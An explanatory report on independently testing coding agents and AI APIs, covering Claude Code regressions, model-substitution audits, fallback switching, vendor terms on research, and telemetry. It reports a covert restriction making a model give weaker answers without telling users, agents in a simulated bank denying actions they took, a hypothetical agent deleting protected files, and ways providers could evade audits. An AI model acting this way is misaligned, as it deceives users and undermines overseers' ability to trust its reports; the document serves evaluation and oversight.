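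Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long at the high setting that the program appeared frozen. In its internal tests, medium effort was slightly less capable and much faster on most tasks. The company announced the change in a dialog in the product, but users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic now calls the decision "the wrong tradeoff" and has set the default to high, or higher for Opus 4.7.

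The bug came from an attempt to save time. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation, so the model has a record of why it made each edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, but the cache expires when a session sits idle. On March 26 the company shipped a change that was meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, the harness deleted it again on every later turn. If the user sent a message while the model was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. The agent kept working with less and less record of its own decisions. Anthropic believes the bug also made some users reach their usage limits faster, because each deletion made the cached text unusable.

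The third change came with Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length. Anthropic told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing showed no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines of the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. On one of them, both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did 3% worse with the instruction in place.

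Anthropic's engineers needed more than a week to confirm the cause of the bug, even though they had the source code, the server records and the full reasoning. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of software tests. An experiment that ran only on Anthropic's internal servers made it harder to reproduce. A separate change to the display of reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so the engineers missed it even when they tried the public version. Anthropic says it was able to find and fix the problems because users sent feedback or posted reproducible examples.

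Some people routinely use sessions that have been left idle for an hour, which Anthropic describes as a corner case. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a blog note on Anthropic's account, Willison (2026) counted 11 such sessions open on his computer and estimated that he spends more time in them than in new ones. A benchmark that starts each task in a fresh session would never have triggered the bug.

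Test results also depended on the date. Two of the three faults overlapped from March 26 to April 7, but none was active between April 10 and April 16. Someone who carefully tested Claude Code that week could have correctly reported that these faults were absent, while users were still complaining about problems from the week before.

### What a user could infer from saved sessions

One heavy user worked out part of Anthropic's explanation before the company published it. *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) analyses 6,852 session files that Claude Code saved between January 30 and April 1. Nolan and InfoQ attribute the analysis, posted on the code-sharing site GitHub, to Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. Claude did the analysis and wrote the text, so its interpretations are worth checking, though the underlying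 counts are simple.

The agent read 6.6 files for each one it edited until mid-February, but only 2.0 after March 8. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6% to 34%. Once the files no longer contained the model's reasoning, benvanik could still estimate its length from the signature, a string attached to each block of reasoning. The two lengths were closely related, with a correlation of 0.97 over 7,146 blocks where both were present. By this estimate, the typical block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February.

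Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny and named two changes that could have reduced the thinking. On February 9 Anthropic had made adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think, the default for Opus 4.6. In early March it had lowered the default effort. So benvanik was right that the product had changed and that the change involved reasoning. The analysis dated the start of the decline to February, earlier than any of the three faults Anthropic later listed.

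But benvanik also linked the decline to the hiding of the reasoning, because both happened in the same weeks. Cherny replied that the setting changed only the display, not the thinking. The session files could not show who was right, because only Anthropic had the hidden text. They also could not support benvanik's suggestion that Anthropic rationed thinking according to how busy its servers were. The estimates varied by time of day, but some hours had very few blocks (one had 13), and the kind of work may also have varied. Anthropic says it never intentionally degrades its models.

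In February benvanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project, but in early March ran five to ten or more at a time across ten projects. This change in the user's work could explain some of the fall in reading before editing. The files also ended six days after the deletion bug began, and the ratio of reads to edits had already reached its lowest point by then, so nobody could have used them to isolate the bug's effect.

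The report's author and bcherny left one disagreement unresolved. The author wrote that thinking stayed shallow even at maximum effort and with adaptive thinking switched off. If that is accurate, neither change in the defaults explains the shallow thinking, and nothing in Anthropic's later account explains it for the weeks before March 26. Another commenter asked whether the author had run the same prompts in Claude Code under a subscription and with an API key. This would have been a much better test than comparing February with March, because the harness and the tasks would have stayed the same.

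### How many runs does it take to notice?

Suppose that an agent's success rate falls from 70% to 67%, roughly the size of the loss Anthropic found from the brevity instruction. A tester runs the old version on one random set of tasks and the new version on another. She accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance, called the power of the test, of detecting a real fall. The number of runs she needs for each version is approximately

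n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, z₁ is 1.96 for a 5% false-alarm rate in a two-sided test, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80% power. (z₁ + z₂)² is about 7.85, so n = 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.2211) / 0.0009, or about 3,760 runs per version.

That is 7,520 runs in all. At the prices Li and colleagues paid to run GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4, these runs would cost about $35,000 in the cheapest harness and $150,000 in the most expensive. The cost could be higher, because Anthropic did not say whether its 3% drop was in percentage points or a proportion of the original score. A proportional drop would lower a 70% score to 67.9%, and detecting that would take about 7,600 runs per version.

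The tester can get by with far fewer runs if she gives both versions the same tasks. Many tasks are so easy or so hard that both versions get the same result, and she can learn which version is better only from the tasks on which the results differ. If d is the share of such tasks, she needs approximately 7.85 × d / 0.0009 tasks, each run once per version. With d at 10% (6.5% of tasks passed only by the old version and 3.5% only by the new one), she needs about 870 tasks. With d at 20%, she needs about 1,740. This advantage disappears if success on each task is mostly luck. If every task had the same 70% chance of success under the old version and 67% under the new one, d would be 43% and she would again need about 3,760.

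Pairing works only if she knows which version produced each result. Suppose she has results for 870 tasks on the old version, and the vendor ships the new one halfway through her second pass. Half the results from that pass then come from the old version, and the expected difference shrinks from 3 points to 1.5. If d stays at 10%, her chance of detecting the fall drops from 80% to about 29%, and she would need four times as many tasks to get back to 80%. The problem is worse if she sorted her tasks by difficulty, because the version would then change along with the difficulty of the tasks.

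The usual precaution is to alternate the two versions throughout the test, so that anything else that changes affects both equally. This requires the old version to remain available. The brevity instruction was in place for only four days, so an outsider with no earlier results for comparison would have had to notice it, design a test and run it in that time. Anthropic has since promised to introduce risky changes more gradually and test them more widely. This should benefit users, but gradual releases make it harder for an outside tester to know which version she has.

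Some changes may show up sooner in measures of behavior than in success rates. For example, benvanik's ratio of reads to edits fell by 70%, a drop big enough to see without a large experiment. A drop of that size shows that the agent is working differently, but does not by itself show that the results are worse.

### Is the API serving the model it names?

Researchers have developed much cheaper tests for a narrower question, which is whether the model behind an API is the one the provider advertises. A provider could save money by serving a smaller model or a quantised one, meaning a copy stored with less numerical precision. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated this as a comparison of two samples of text. The tester collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted copy of the model, and measures how far apart the two samples are:

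distance = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

In this formula, x and x′ are answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are answers from the API, and E is an average over pairs. The function k counts the positions where two answers have the same token. If the two sources are identical, the distance is close to zero. It grows when answers from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble answers from the other source. To judge whether a distance could be due to chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the two groups many times and recalculate the distance each time.

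With about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantised and otherwise altered models. Gao and colleagues then applied it to 31 commercial endpoints, each of which was one provider's service for one of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them differed from the weights Meta had released, and each check cost less than a dollar. A provider may have configured the model differently or made a mistake, so a difference does not prove cheating.

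*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) showed how a dishonest provider could avoid detection. When only 20% of the answers came from a quantised substitute, the equality test did no better than chance. Asking the model for its name didn't help, because a quantised model gives the same name and a system prompt can change the answer. A provider could also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the real model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore recommends prompts that look like ordinary traffic. Cai and colleagues got a stronger signal from log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each token, but many providers don't return them, and the tester needs their own copy of the model for comparison.

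*API-TAIL* (2026) largely solves the problem of partial substitution for models with public weights. The tester runs the advertised model on her own machine and calculates how unlikely each of the API's answers would be if that model had written it. Honest choices by the provider, such as a default system prompt or a different level of randomness, tend to shift all the answers together, so the method adjusts for this shift and then counts the answers that remain very unlikely. With 200 requests, it detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 trials with different substitutes and settings, and it raised false alarms on honest endpoints in at most 7% of audits. In one trial it never detected the substitute, which was the previous release of the same model.

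Testers of closed models such as Claude and GPT have no trusted copy to compare against. They can compare a reseller's API with the vendor's official one, as *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) does. The paper found that one reseller's GPT-5 differed statistically from OpenAI's on two benchmarks, and it cautions that passing the test does not certify a reseller as honest. If testers suspect the vendor itself, they can only compare its API with earlier results from the same API.

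Such monitoring has become very cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) followed 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months, using log probabilities where providers returned them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) does not need log probabilities. Its method searches for prompts on which two possible first tokens are almost exactly tied. When randomness is set to its minimum, a model gives the same first token to most prompts every time, even after a slight change to the model. On a tied prompt it alternates between two tokens, and a slight change is enough to make one of them disappear. In 23 days of monitoring 53 endpoints, Chauvin and colleagues found lasting changes on eight. One provider's public change log confirmed that it had caused one of these changes by redirecting requests for a Mistral model to a different,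 larger model. Hourly checks with this method would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

None of these methods transfers easily to a product such as Claude Code. The harness adds its own instructions and is updated often, so the product's answers will differ from the API's even when the model is the same. The user may have no control over randomness. The first tokens the model produces usually belong to its hidden reasoning, which is why Chauvin and colleagues' method failed on two endpoints that concealed the reasoning. In a task with many steps, one different tool call early on changes what the model sees next, so the two samples are soon answers to different prompts. The harness may also legitimately use a second model, as Claude Code does with Haiku.

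When the harness runs on the user's machine, a tester could record one complete request from it, send that request repeatedly through both the subscription and the API, and compare only the model's next step. A difference between the two sets of responses would suggest a cause on the vendor's servers, since the harness's request would be the same in both. She still could not tell whether that cause was the model, the amount of thinking or an instruction added on the server.

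### Which model answered?

The launch of Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 made this an everyday problem for testers, although Anthropic disclosed most of the switching. Anthropic judged that the underlying model's skill in hacking and biology could help attackers cause serious damage, so it put separate classifiers in front of the model. When these flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing one, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic said it would tell users each time, and that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch.

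Benchmarks set off the classifiers much more often than ordinary sessions do. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Opus took over on about 8% of the tasks in the main index run by Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long agent tasks, Fable 5 refused about 35%. Testers had to decide how to score the blocked questions, and Vals AI, another testing company, published results both ways. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when they counted as failures. The first score reflects what a customer gets with the substitute switched on, and the second what they get without it. Neither measures how much science the underlying model knows, because the blocked questions never reached it.

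Agents' Last Exam ran Fable 5 in Claude Code, which recorded each switch to another model in a separate log entry, not in the answer. The paper used the logs to separate the results. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and 17.6% of the tasks with a switch ended in a pass. The two groups cover different subjects, so the gap does not measure the difference between the models. But anyone who read only the answers would have attributed every result to Fable 5.

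The mistake could be serious in cybersecurity. Anthropic wrote in the system card, the safety report published with the model, that Fable 5 performs similarly to Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks because of the switching, while Mythos 5 scores much higher on skills such as writing attack code. A tester who did not know which model had answered might conclude that the new model was no better at hacking than the old one, which would be badly wrong about the model even though it is true of the product most customers receive.

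Testers who use the API can now trace most switches between models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the API returns a refusal by default, and a customer who asks for a substitute model gets a response that names the model that produced it. After one switch, the API may send later turns in the conversation directly to the weaker model for about an hour. These turns lack the usual marker of a switch, so the tester has to check the model's name on every turn. Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), does this automatically. UK AISI's *Fallbacks* warns that a refusal normally scores zero, like a real failure, unless the tester sets Inspect to stop and report it.

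An agent can also trigger a classifier with material the tester never wrote. Anthropic says its checks cover files, saved memory and web search results as well as the user's message. Two runs of the same task could therefore end on different models if the agent opened different web pages. If a conversation in Anthropic's apps starts on Opus 5 or Opus 5.5 and triggers a switch, it stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back.

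The safeguards kept some testers away. Anthropic required customers to let it store their Fable 5 requests and answers for 30 days, to help detect attacks spread over many requests. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, declined to run its verified evaluation because storage would have exposed its private questions.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic had designed Fable 5 to give weaker answers, without telling the user, to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building systems to train large models. Anthropic estimated that the restriction affected about 0.03% of traffic and defended it as a way to avoid helping the actors most willing to break its terms. AI researchers, including some who usually support the company, objected strongly, and by the next day Anthropic had apologised and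 promised to make the restriction visible. Under the original policy, the response would still have correctly named Fable 5 as the model, so someone testing how well it could do AI research would have recorded a low score with no sign in the logs that Anthropic had lowered it.

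## What do vendors' terms allow researchers to do?

To expose a hidden limit like the one Anthropic built into Fable 5, a researcher would have to send many automated requests, compare the results with those from other models and publish what she found. She must first accept the vendor's contract. The current terms of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXSI (formerly xAI) leave room for this kind of test through the paid API, but much less for probing safeguards or automating a consumer subscription.

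### Which contract applies

The rules depend on how the researcher gets access. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood on November 23, 2026, cover API keys. Its *Consumer Terms of Service*, in force since October 8, 2025, cover individual plans, including Claude Code on the Free, Pro and Max plans. Two people running the same version of Claude Code can therefore have different obligations if one logs in with a subscription and the other with an API key.

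OpenAI makes a similar division. Its *Terms of Use* (2026), effective January 1, apply to individuals, while its *Services Agreement* (June 2025 version) applies to businesses and API customers. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* took effect on March 23, 2026. The tracking service ConductAtlas (2026) recorded a later change on September 3 that only replaced one model's name with another's. SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026), effective August 14, binds all its customers, and its separate terms for businesses and consumers date from October 27.

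| Activity | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | SpaceXSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Banned | Banned | Banned for any component | Banned |
| Helping competitors | No building of competing products or services | No use of outputs to develop competing models | No development of competing models | No competing models or products, even indirectly |
| Automated access | Open through the API; on consumer plans, only with explicit permission | No automated extraction of data or outputs on consumer plans | Open through the API | Open through the API; otherwise only with authorization |
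| Bypassing safeguards | Banned on consumer plans | Banned on consumer plans | Banned in the 2024 terms | Banned without written consent or a place on an official red team |
| Publishing test results | No ban in the commercial terms | No ban in the consumer terms | Limits on output from some preview products | Non-public test versions are confidential |
| Suspension | On reasonable belief of a breach | If OpenAI determines there was a breach | Possible during an investigation | Businesses usually get two business days to fix a breach; consumers get no notice |

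Running an ordinary benchmark through the API seems to break none of these rules, and the customer owns the outputs under Anthropic's, OpenAI's and SpaceXSI's terms. It is less clear whether the rules allow work that goes beyond counting successes.

Some vendors' terms restrict reverse engineering. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) prohibited customers from extracting or replicating the underlying models, and the 2026 version extends this to every component of the service. OpenAI forbids attempts to "discover the source code or underlying components" of its services. Read literally, that could cover a test like Chauvin and colleagues', which infers from outputs that the model behind an API has changed. OpenAI probably doesn't intend this, but the clause has no exception for research. Codex's public code is safer to study, because OpenAI's terms leave open-source software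 under its own licenses. A researcher who decompiles Claude Code to learn what it adds to a conversation has no such protection, though Anthropic's consumer terms make an exception where the law overrides their ban on reverse engineering.

The competition clauses are also broad. Anthropic's API customers may not use the service "to build a competing product or service", and a university group's free harness arguably competes with Claude Code. Using Claude's results to improve that harness comes closer to what the clause forbids than testing Claude in it does, but many researchers do both in the same project.

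Rules on safeguards affect safety research most directly. SpaceXSI bans "jailbreaking, adversarial prompting, or prompt injection", the last of which means hiding instructions in material an agent will read. HarnessRisk measures how often attacks on an agent succeed, so an experiment like it using Grok would need the company's consent.

Vendors' terms mostly allow publication, with some exceptions. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* permit testing but bar customers from disclosing the output to third parties without written permission. Google exempts a list of models, including Gemini 3 Flash, on its enterprise agent platform. For a preview product that is not exempt, a researcher could perhaps publish a score but not the transcripts others would need to check it. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for businesses forbid customers to let any third party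 train a model on the outputs, so publicly posting a large set of Grok trajectories is risky.

In its consumer terms, Anthropic forbids conduct that it reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". A critical paper based on tests from a personal account could fall under this clause. Anthropic may well never use it that way, but a cautious university lawyer would advise using the API, whose terms have no equivalent. API customers, however, must defend Anthropic against outside claims arising from a breach of its usage policy, and the contract's cap on damages doesn't apply to this duty.

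### What companies enforce and what researchers avoid

Researchers have published many jailbreaks of commercial models, although the vendors' terms forbid them. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) observes that users regularly violate such terms and questions whether the restrictions mean much in practice.

Vendors do enforce their terms, however. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney suspended accounts during public-interest research. They withheld most details to protect the people involved, but they describe one case in which an artist showed that Midjourney's image generator reproduced copyrighted material. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist's account without warning or explanation, which cost the artist hundreds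 of dollars in lost subscriptions. By contrast, they found OpenAI's enforcement "often lax".

The best-documented actions are against companies. VentureBeat reported that Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API in August 2025. According to sources who spoke to Wired, OpenAI had been using Claude to benchmark its own models and test safety responses. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to OpenAI engineers' use of Anthropic's coding tools, so it is unclear how much the benchmarking mattered to the decision. In January 2026, xAI staff reportedly lost access to Claude in the code editor Cursor for similar reasons. Neither case shows that Anthropic would treat an independent evaluator as a competitor, but a lab that builds models and publishes evaluations of other companies' models has more reason to worry.

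Researchers also avoid some work that nobody has stopped them from doing. Longpre and colleagues report that many wait to see what happens to others before starting, test milder attacks than the ones they think important, or share findings only with close contacts. This evidence comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research. It excludes people whom the terms deterred altogether, so the effect could be larger than they describe, but nobody has measured it.

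A more recent paper, *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026), compares the terms of five vendors as of November 2025. It found that OpenAI requires its own review and approval for national security uses, but found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic bans systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and this ban could cover ordinary psychological research. The study did not include interviews with affected researchers, so it shows where the wording is uncertain but not how often the wording has stopped a project.

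A ban is especially damaging because the appeal goes to the company that imposed it. OpenAI and SpaceXSI send consumers to their support teams, and Anthropic sends users to its support center. SpaceXSI's consumer *Terms of Service* (2026) allow suspension without notice at the company's sole discretion. A clause that ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026 lets Google stop a service while it investigates suspected misconduct. Users often learn little about why a company acted against them. According to Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024), only three of ten leading developers disclosed how they enforced their policies in 2023, and only two gave users any justification when they enforced them.

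### Subscriptions in third-party harnesses

In 2026 the most visible dispute over terms concerned price. Programs such as OpenCode let people use a flat-rate Claude subscription outside Claude Code by spoofing, or sending Anthropic's server the identifying information that Claude Code would send. Anthropic began blocking these programs on January 9, according to AI Hackers' *Anthropic ToS Changes 2025*. Thariq Shihipar, who works on Claude Code, confirmed the block and said Anthropic was reversing automatic bans that its abuse filters had mistakenly imposed on some accounts.

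In February Anthropic revised its documentation to bar the use of subscription logins in third-party tools. It called this a clarification and said it would "not be canceling accounts", according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*, which also mentions reports of disabled accounts. Subscriptions later stopped covering third-party agent tools. In May Anthropic restored support, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors*. Paying subscribers would receive a separate monthly credit for third-party harnesses such as OpenClaw, instead of drawing on their ordinary allowance.

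The May rule lets subscribers try Claude in another harness, but it doesn't restore flat-rate access, and a large experiment would soon use up any modest credit. Anthropic changed its position several times in five months, so anyone planning a study on a subscription should check the rule again before starting.

Google appears to have acted more harshly, though the evidence comes from its customers. *Please stop banning paid Antigravity subscribers for using OpenClaw (Error 403)*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes account suspensions without warning and automated rejections of appeals. Another user reports a ban for using OpenCode. These accounts don't include Google's side, so the number of bans and the exact reasons are uncertain. For a related product, Gemini CLI, Shigeoka (2026) quotes a clause in *Gemini CLI Is Apache 2.0 Licensed, but Read the Terms of Service* that restricts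 using third-party software to directly access the services behind it. Gemini CLI's open license lets a researcher change the harness's code, but it does not give her program a right to use Google's servers.

OpenAI took the opposite approach. After Anthropic's January block, OpenCode's creator, Dax Raad, announced that he was working with OpenAI to let Codex subscribers use their plans inside OpenCode. In May, OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of Codex. Letting subscribers use their plans in outside tools helps researchers, but it also helps OpenAI win customers from Anthropic. Axios also expects every vendor to move away from unlimited use eventually.

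### What the API route costs

Throughout the dispute, researchers could run Claude in any harness by paying for the API, so the main effect on them was cost. Suppose a team compares one leading model in four harnesses, running each of the 63 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4 three times per harness. At Li and colleagues' prices for GPT-6 Astra ($4.66 to $19.94 a task), these 756 runs would cost between about $3,500 and $15,100. Adding a second model at similar prices would double the cost.

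A subscription might cost much less. A Hacker News user quoted by VentureBeat estimated that a month of Claude Code could easily use more than $1,000 worth of tokens at API prices, when Anthropic's top plan cost $200 a month. If the team got $1,000 of use from each $200 month, the study would cost about $700 to $3,000. This comparison is rough because the estimate comes from one user and concerns Claude, while Li and colleagues' prices are for GPT.

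But at that rate a single subscription would take three and a half to fifteen months to finish the runs. The vendor would probably change the model or the server's behavior in that time, which would spoil the comparison. The API is the better choice for a controlled experiment, even where subscriptions are allowed. Where they aren't, the restriction most affects people without a research budget, who could otherwise have done a small study with a plan they already had.

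The restrictions also rule out comparing the subscription and the API by replaying a recorded Claude Code request through both. To use the subscription, the tester's replay program would have to present itself as Claude Code, which Anthropic's January block targets. She could instead run the real Claude Code with each kind of login, but the harness might then send different requests, and she would not know whether any difference in the results came from the server.

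### Do the vendors' reasons require these limits?

Computing cost is the best reason for limiting subscriptions. Axios notes that a person might send dozens or hundreds of prompts a day, while an autonomous agent can generate thousands of requests. A flat price works only if most customers use far less than the heaviest ones. But Anthropic's own Claude Code can also run for hours unattended. In late 2025 a popular plugin kept it in a loop, feeding each failure back until the code passed its tests. The load depends more on the amount of work than on who wrote the harness, so a vendor can control the cost by capping or metering usage without excluding anyone's software. The separate credit Anthropic introduced in May comes close to this.

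Shihipar gave a different reason for the block, saying that third-party harnesses cause bugs and usage patterns that Anthropic cannot properly diagnose, and that users often blame the model when a harness fails. The problem is real, because without telemetry from the harness, Anthropic sees the requests but not what the user's program did with the answers. A program that poses as Claude Code can also distort Anthropic's view of how Claude Code performs. These problems justify requiring each harness to identify itself and declining to provide support for third-party ones, but they do not justify excluding them, since Anthropic already accepts the same harnesses through the API, where it has the same difficulty.

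Abuse detection is harder to reconcile with research. An automated program on a personal plan can look like a stolen or resold account, and a researcher testing safeguards sends many of the same prompts as an attacker. A vendor can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, but it can ask them to verify who they are. Anthropic already requires its API customers to cooperate with reasonable requests to verify their identity and use of the service. The Antigravity user who complained about Google's bans accepted the need to fight abuse and asked for slower service instead of permanent bans. Slowing service would be a reasonable response to heavy traffic, but not to someone trying to extract instructions for an attack.

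Vendors also want to stop rivals from copying their models by training on the outputs, a practice called distillation. Limits on harnesses do little to prevent this, because a rival can pay for the API. Bans on training competing models address it directly, and an evaluator who only publishes scores doesn't break them. But if she releases thousands of complete trajectories so that others can check her work, a rival could train on them too. Sharing them only with reviewers who promise not to use them for training would meet most of the vendor's concern but allow less public scrutiny.

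### A safe harbour for research

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies make two commitments, both covering tests of any behavior the usage policy forbids. Under one, the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. It would waive any conflicting terms and treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking. It would also give up claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. Researchers would test only the systems the company lists, report flaws promptly, keep the details private for an agreed time (usually 90 days), and stop if they came across other people's data. Someone other than the company must be able to judge good faith, because otherwise the promise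 would give critics little protection.

A company that promises not to sue researchers can still ban their accounts, which the technical safe harbour is meant to address. The company could let universities or nonprofit organizations approve researchers in advance. Each organization would have its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Alternatively, the company could review suspensions through a transparent appeals process, ideally with independent reviewers, and restore accounts it had wrongly penalized.

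Longpre and colleagues argue that attackers could not gain protection just by calling themselves researchers, because protection would depend on what a person did, judged after the event. Someone who sold a jailbreak or used it to harm others would have broken the conditions and could still be sued. This defense of the legal commitment is convincing, since an attacker who hides their identity has little fear of a lawsuit anyway.

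Exempting an account from moderation is risky because the company can't take back what the model has already revealed if it later finds that the account's owner was malicious. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are hard to tell from attackers, so they suggest advance review. A company could instead keep its filters running for everyone and promise only a prompt, fair appeal after a suspension. That would give attackers very little and would still remove the risk that a researcher permanently loses an account she needs for other work. It would not help her study what the model does without the filters.

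Companies have adopted only parts of this proposal. In response to an early draft, OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour for security research to "model vulnerability research" and academic research on model safety, though the scope remained ambiguous. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the proposal in March 2024. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven developers it had assessed offered comprehensive protection, although many prominent AI companies had pledged at the White House in 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report flaws. Current terms show little further progress. OpenAI's consumer terms still ban bypassing safeguards and contain no exception for research, and SpaceXSI requires consent in advance.

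Researchers petitioned for an exemption from section 1201 of US copyright law to study bias in generative AI, but in October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused it on the advice of the US Copyright Office. The Office concluded that an exemption would not solve the researchers' difficulties, because they came from companies' control over their own platforms and not from section 1201. In 2022 the Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy does not prevent a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts.

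Davidson and colleagues suggest adding a standard "Research Use" addendum to vendors' terms, similar to existing academic licenses for commercial software and datasets. It would permit genuine research on sensitive topics under ethical oversight. Researchers would know in advance what they may do, instead of guessing how a company will read a vague clause. But a university can provide ethical oversight much more easily than an independent developer can. Longpre and colleagues' approach, which protects anyone who follows the rules, would better serve someone investigating a fault in their own coding agent at home.

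## What can be learned without the vendor's logs?

A developer investigating a fault in her coding agent can read the files it saved on her computer. These may show what went wrong in her sessions, but not how often the same thing happens to other people. Usually only the vendor has records from enough users to measure that.

### What the harness records and who receives it

Anthropic's *Data usage* explains where the data goes when Claude Code runs on the user's own machine:

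| Record | What Anthropic receives | What the user can keep |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and the model's outputs | Everything, normally stored for 30 days, or for five years if a consumer allows training on it | A plain-text copy, which Claude Code deletes after 30 days by default |
| Usage metrics | Speed, reliability and usage patterns, without code or file paths | Metrics and event logs from her own sessions |
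| Satisfaction ratings | The rating alone | Organizations can log ratings themselves |
| Transcripts sent as feedback | The whole conversation, stored for five years if sent by the feedback command and up to six months if sent after a survey | The original files |
| Full reasoning | Everything, because the model runs on the vendor's servers | A summary at most |

Anthropic's own data on how people use Claude Code is incomplete. Users can switch the metrics off, and Claude Code normally leaves them off for customers who reach the model through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Some business customers also have zero data retention, under which Anthropic normally stores no prompts or outputs. Even then, Anthropic may keep a session flagged for a policy violation for up to two years, and its Fable models require storage by default.

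Customers can also collect their own records. Claude Code and Codex both support OpenTelemetry, an open standard for exporting a program's logs, and Anthropic presents this as a way for an organization to track use across all its staff. According to *Codex CLI Observability* (2026), Codex can log each API request, the number of tokens used for reasoning, and whether each tool call was approved or denied. By default it logs the length of a prompt but not its text.

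Accounts differ on what Codex sends to OpenAI. OpenAI's *Codex Telemetry* (January 2026) states that the exporters are off by default and that Codex sends nothing. *Codex CLI Observability with OpenTelemetry* (April 2026), a practitioner's guide, mentions a default exporter that sends metrics to the analytics service Statsig for OpenAI's use. The default may have changed between those dates. Codex's code is public, so users can check what their own version does. With Claude Code, they have to trust the documentation or inspect the program's network traffic.

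None of these exports gives her the full reasoning, the instructions a vendor adds on its server, or anyone else's sessions.

### Fifty failures out of how many?

Suppose a researcher collects 50 sessions in which a coding agent deleted files it had been told to leave alone. If they came from 10,000 sessions, the agent does this once in 200 sessions, but if they came from 100 million, it does so once in two million. For a product with ten million sessions a day, the first rate would mean 50,000 incidents a day and the second would mean five. The researcher can't tell which rate is right without knowing the total number of sessions her 50 came from.

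She could try to measure the failure rate with her own runs. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. For a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 200 sessions, she would need about 600 runs. For one that happens once in two million, she would need about six million. At $4.66 a run, the lowest price Li and colleagues paid for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench 4, the first experiment would cost about $2,800 and the second about $28 million. Even then, she would know the rate only on her own tasks, which may not resemble what users do.

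Transcripts that users volunteer can't by themselves show how common harmful sessions are, because people are more likely to send in a session that went badly. Suppose one session in 10,000 is harmful, and users share 20% of harmful sessions but only 0.1% of ordinary ones. Out of a million sessions, a researcher receives 20 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 ordinary ones. Nearly 2% of her collection is harmful, about 200 times the true rate. She can't correct for this unless she knows how often people share each kind of session.

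Volunteered sessions can also underrepresent failures. Users can't report harm they haven't noticed, and the agents in Huyut's simulated bank sometimes denied actions they had taken. Companies with confidential code may share nothing. Claude Code, for instance, never prompts customers with zero data retention to share a transcript. Volunteered sessions are still good evidence that a failure can happen, and a reproducible one may be enough to find the cause, but they don't reliably show how common the failure is.

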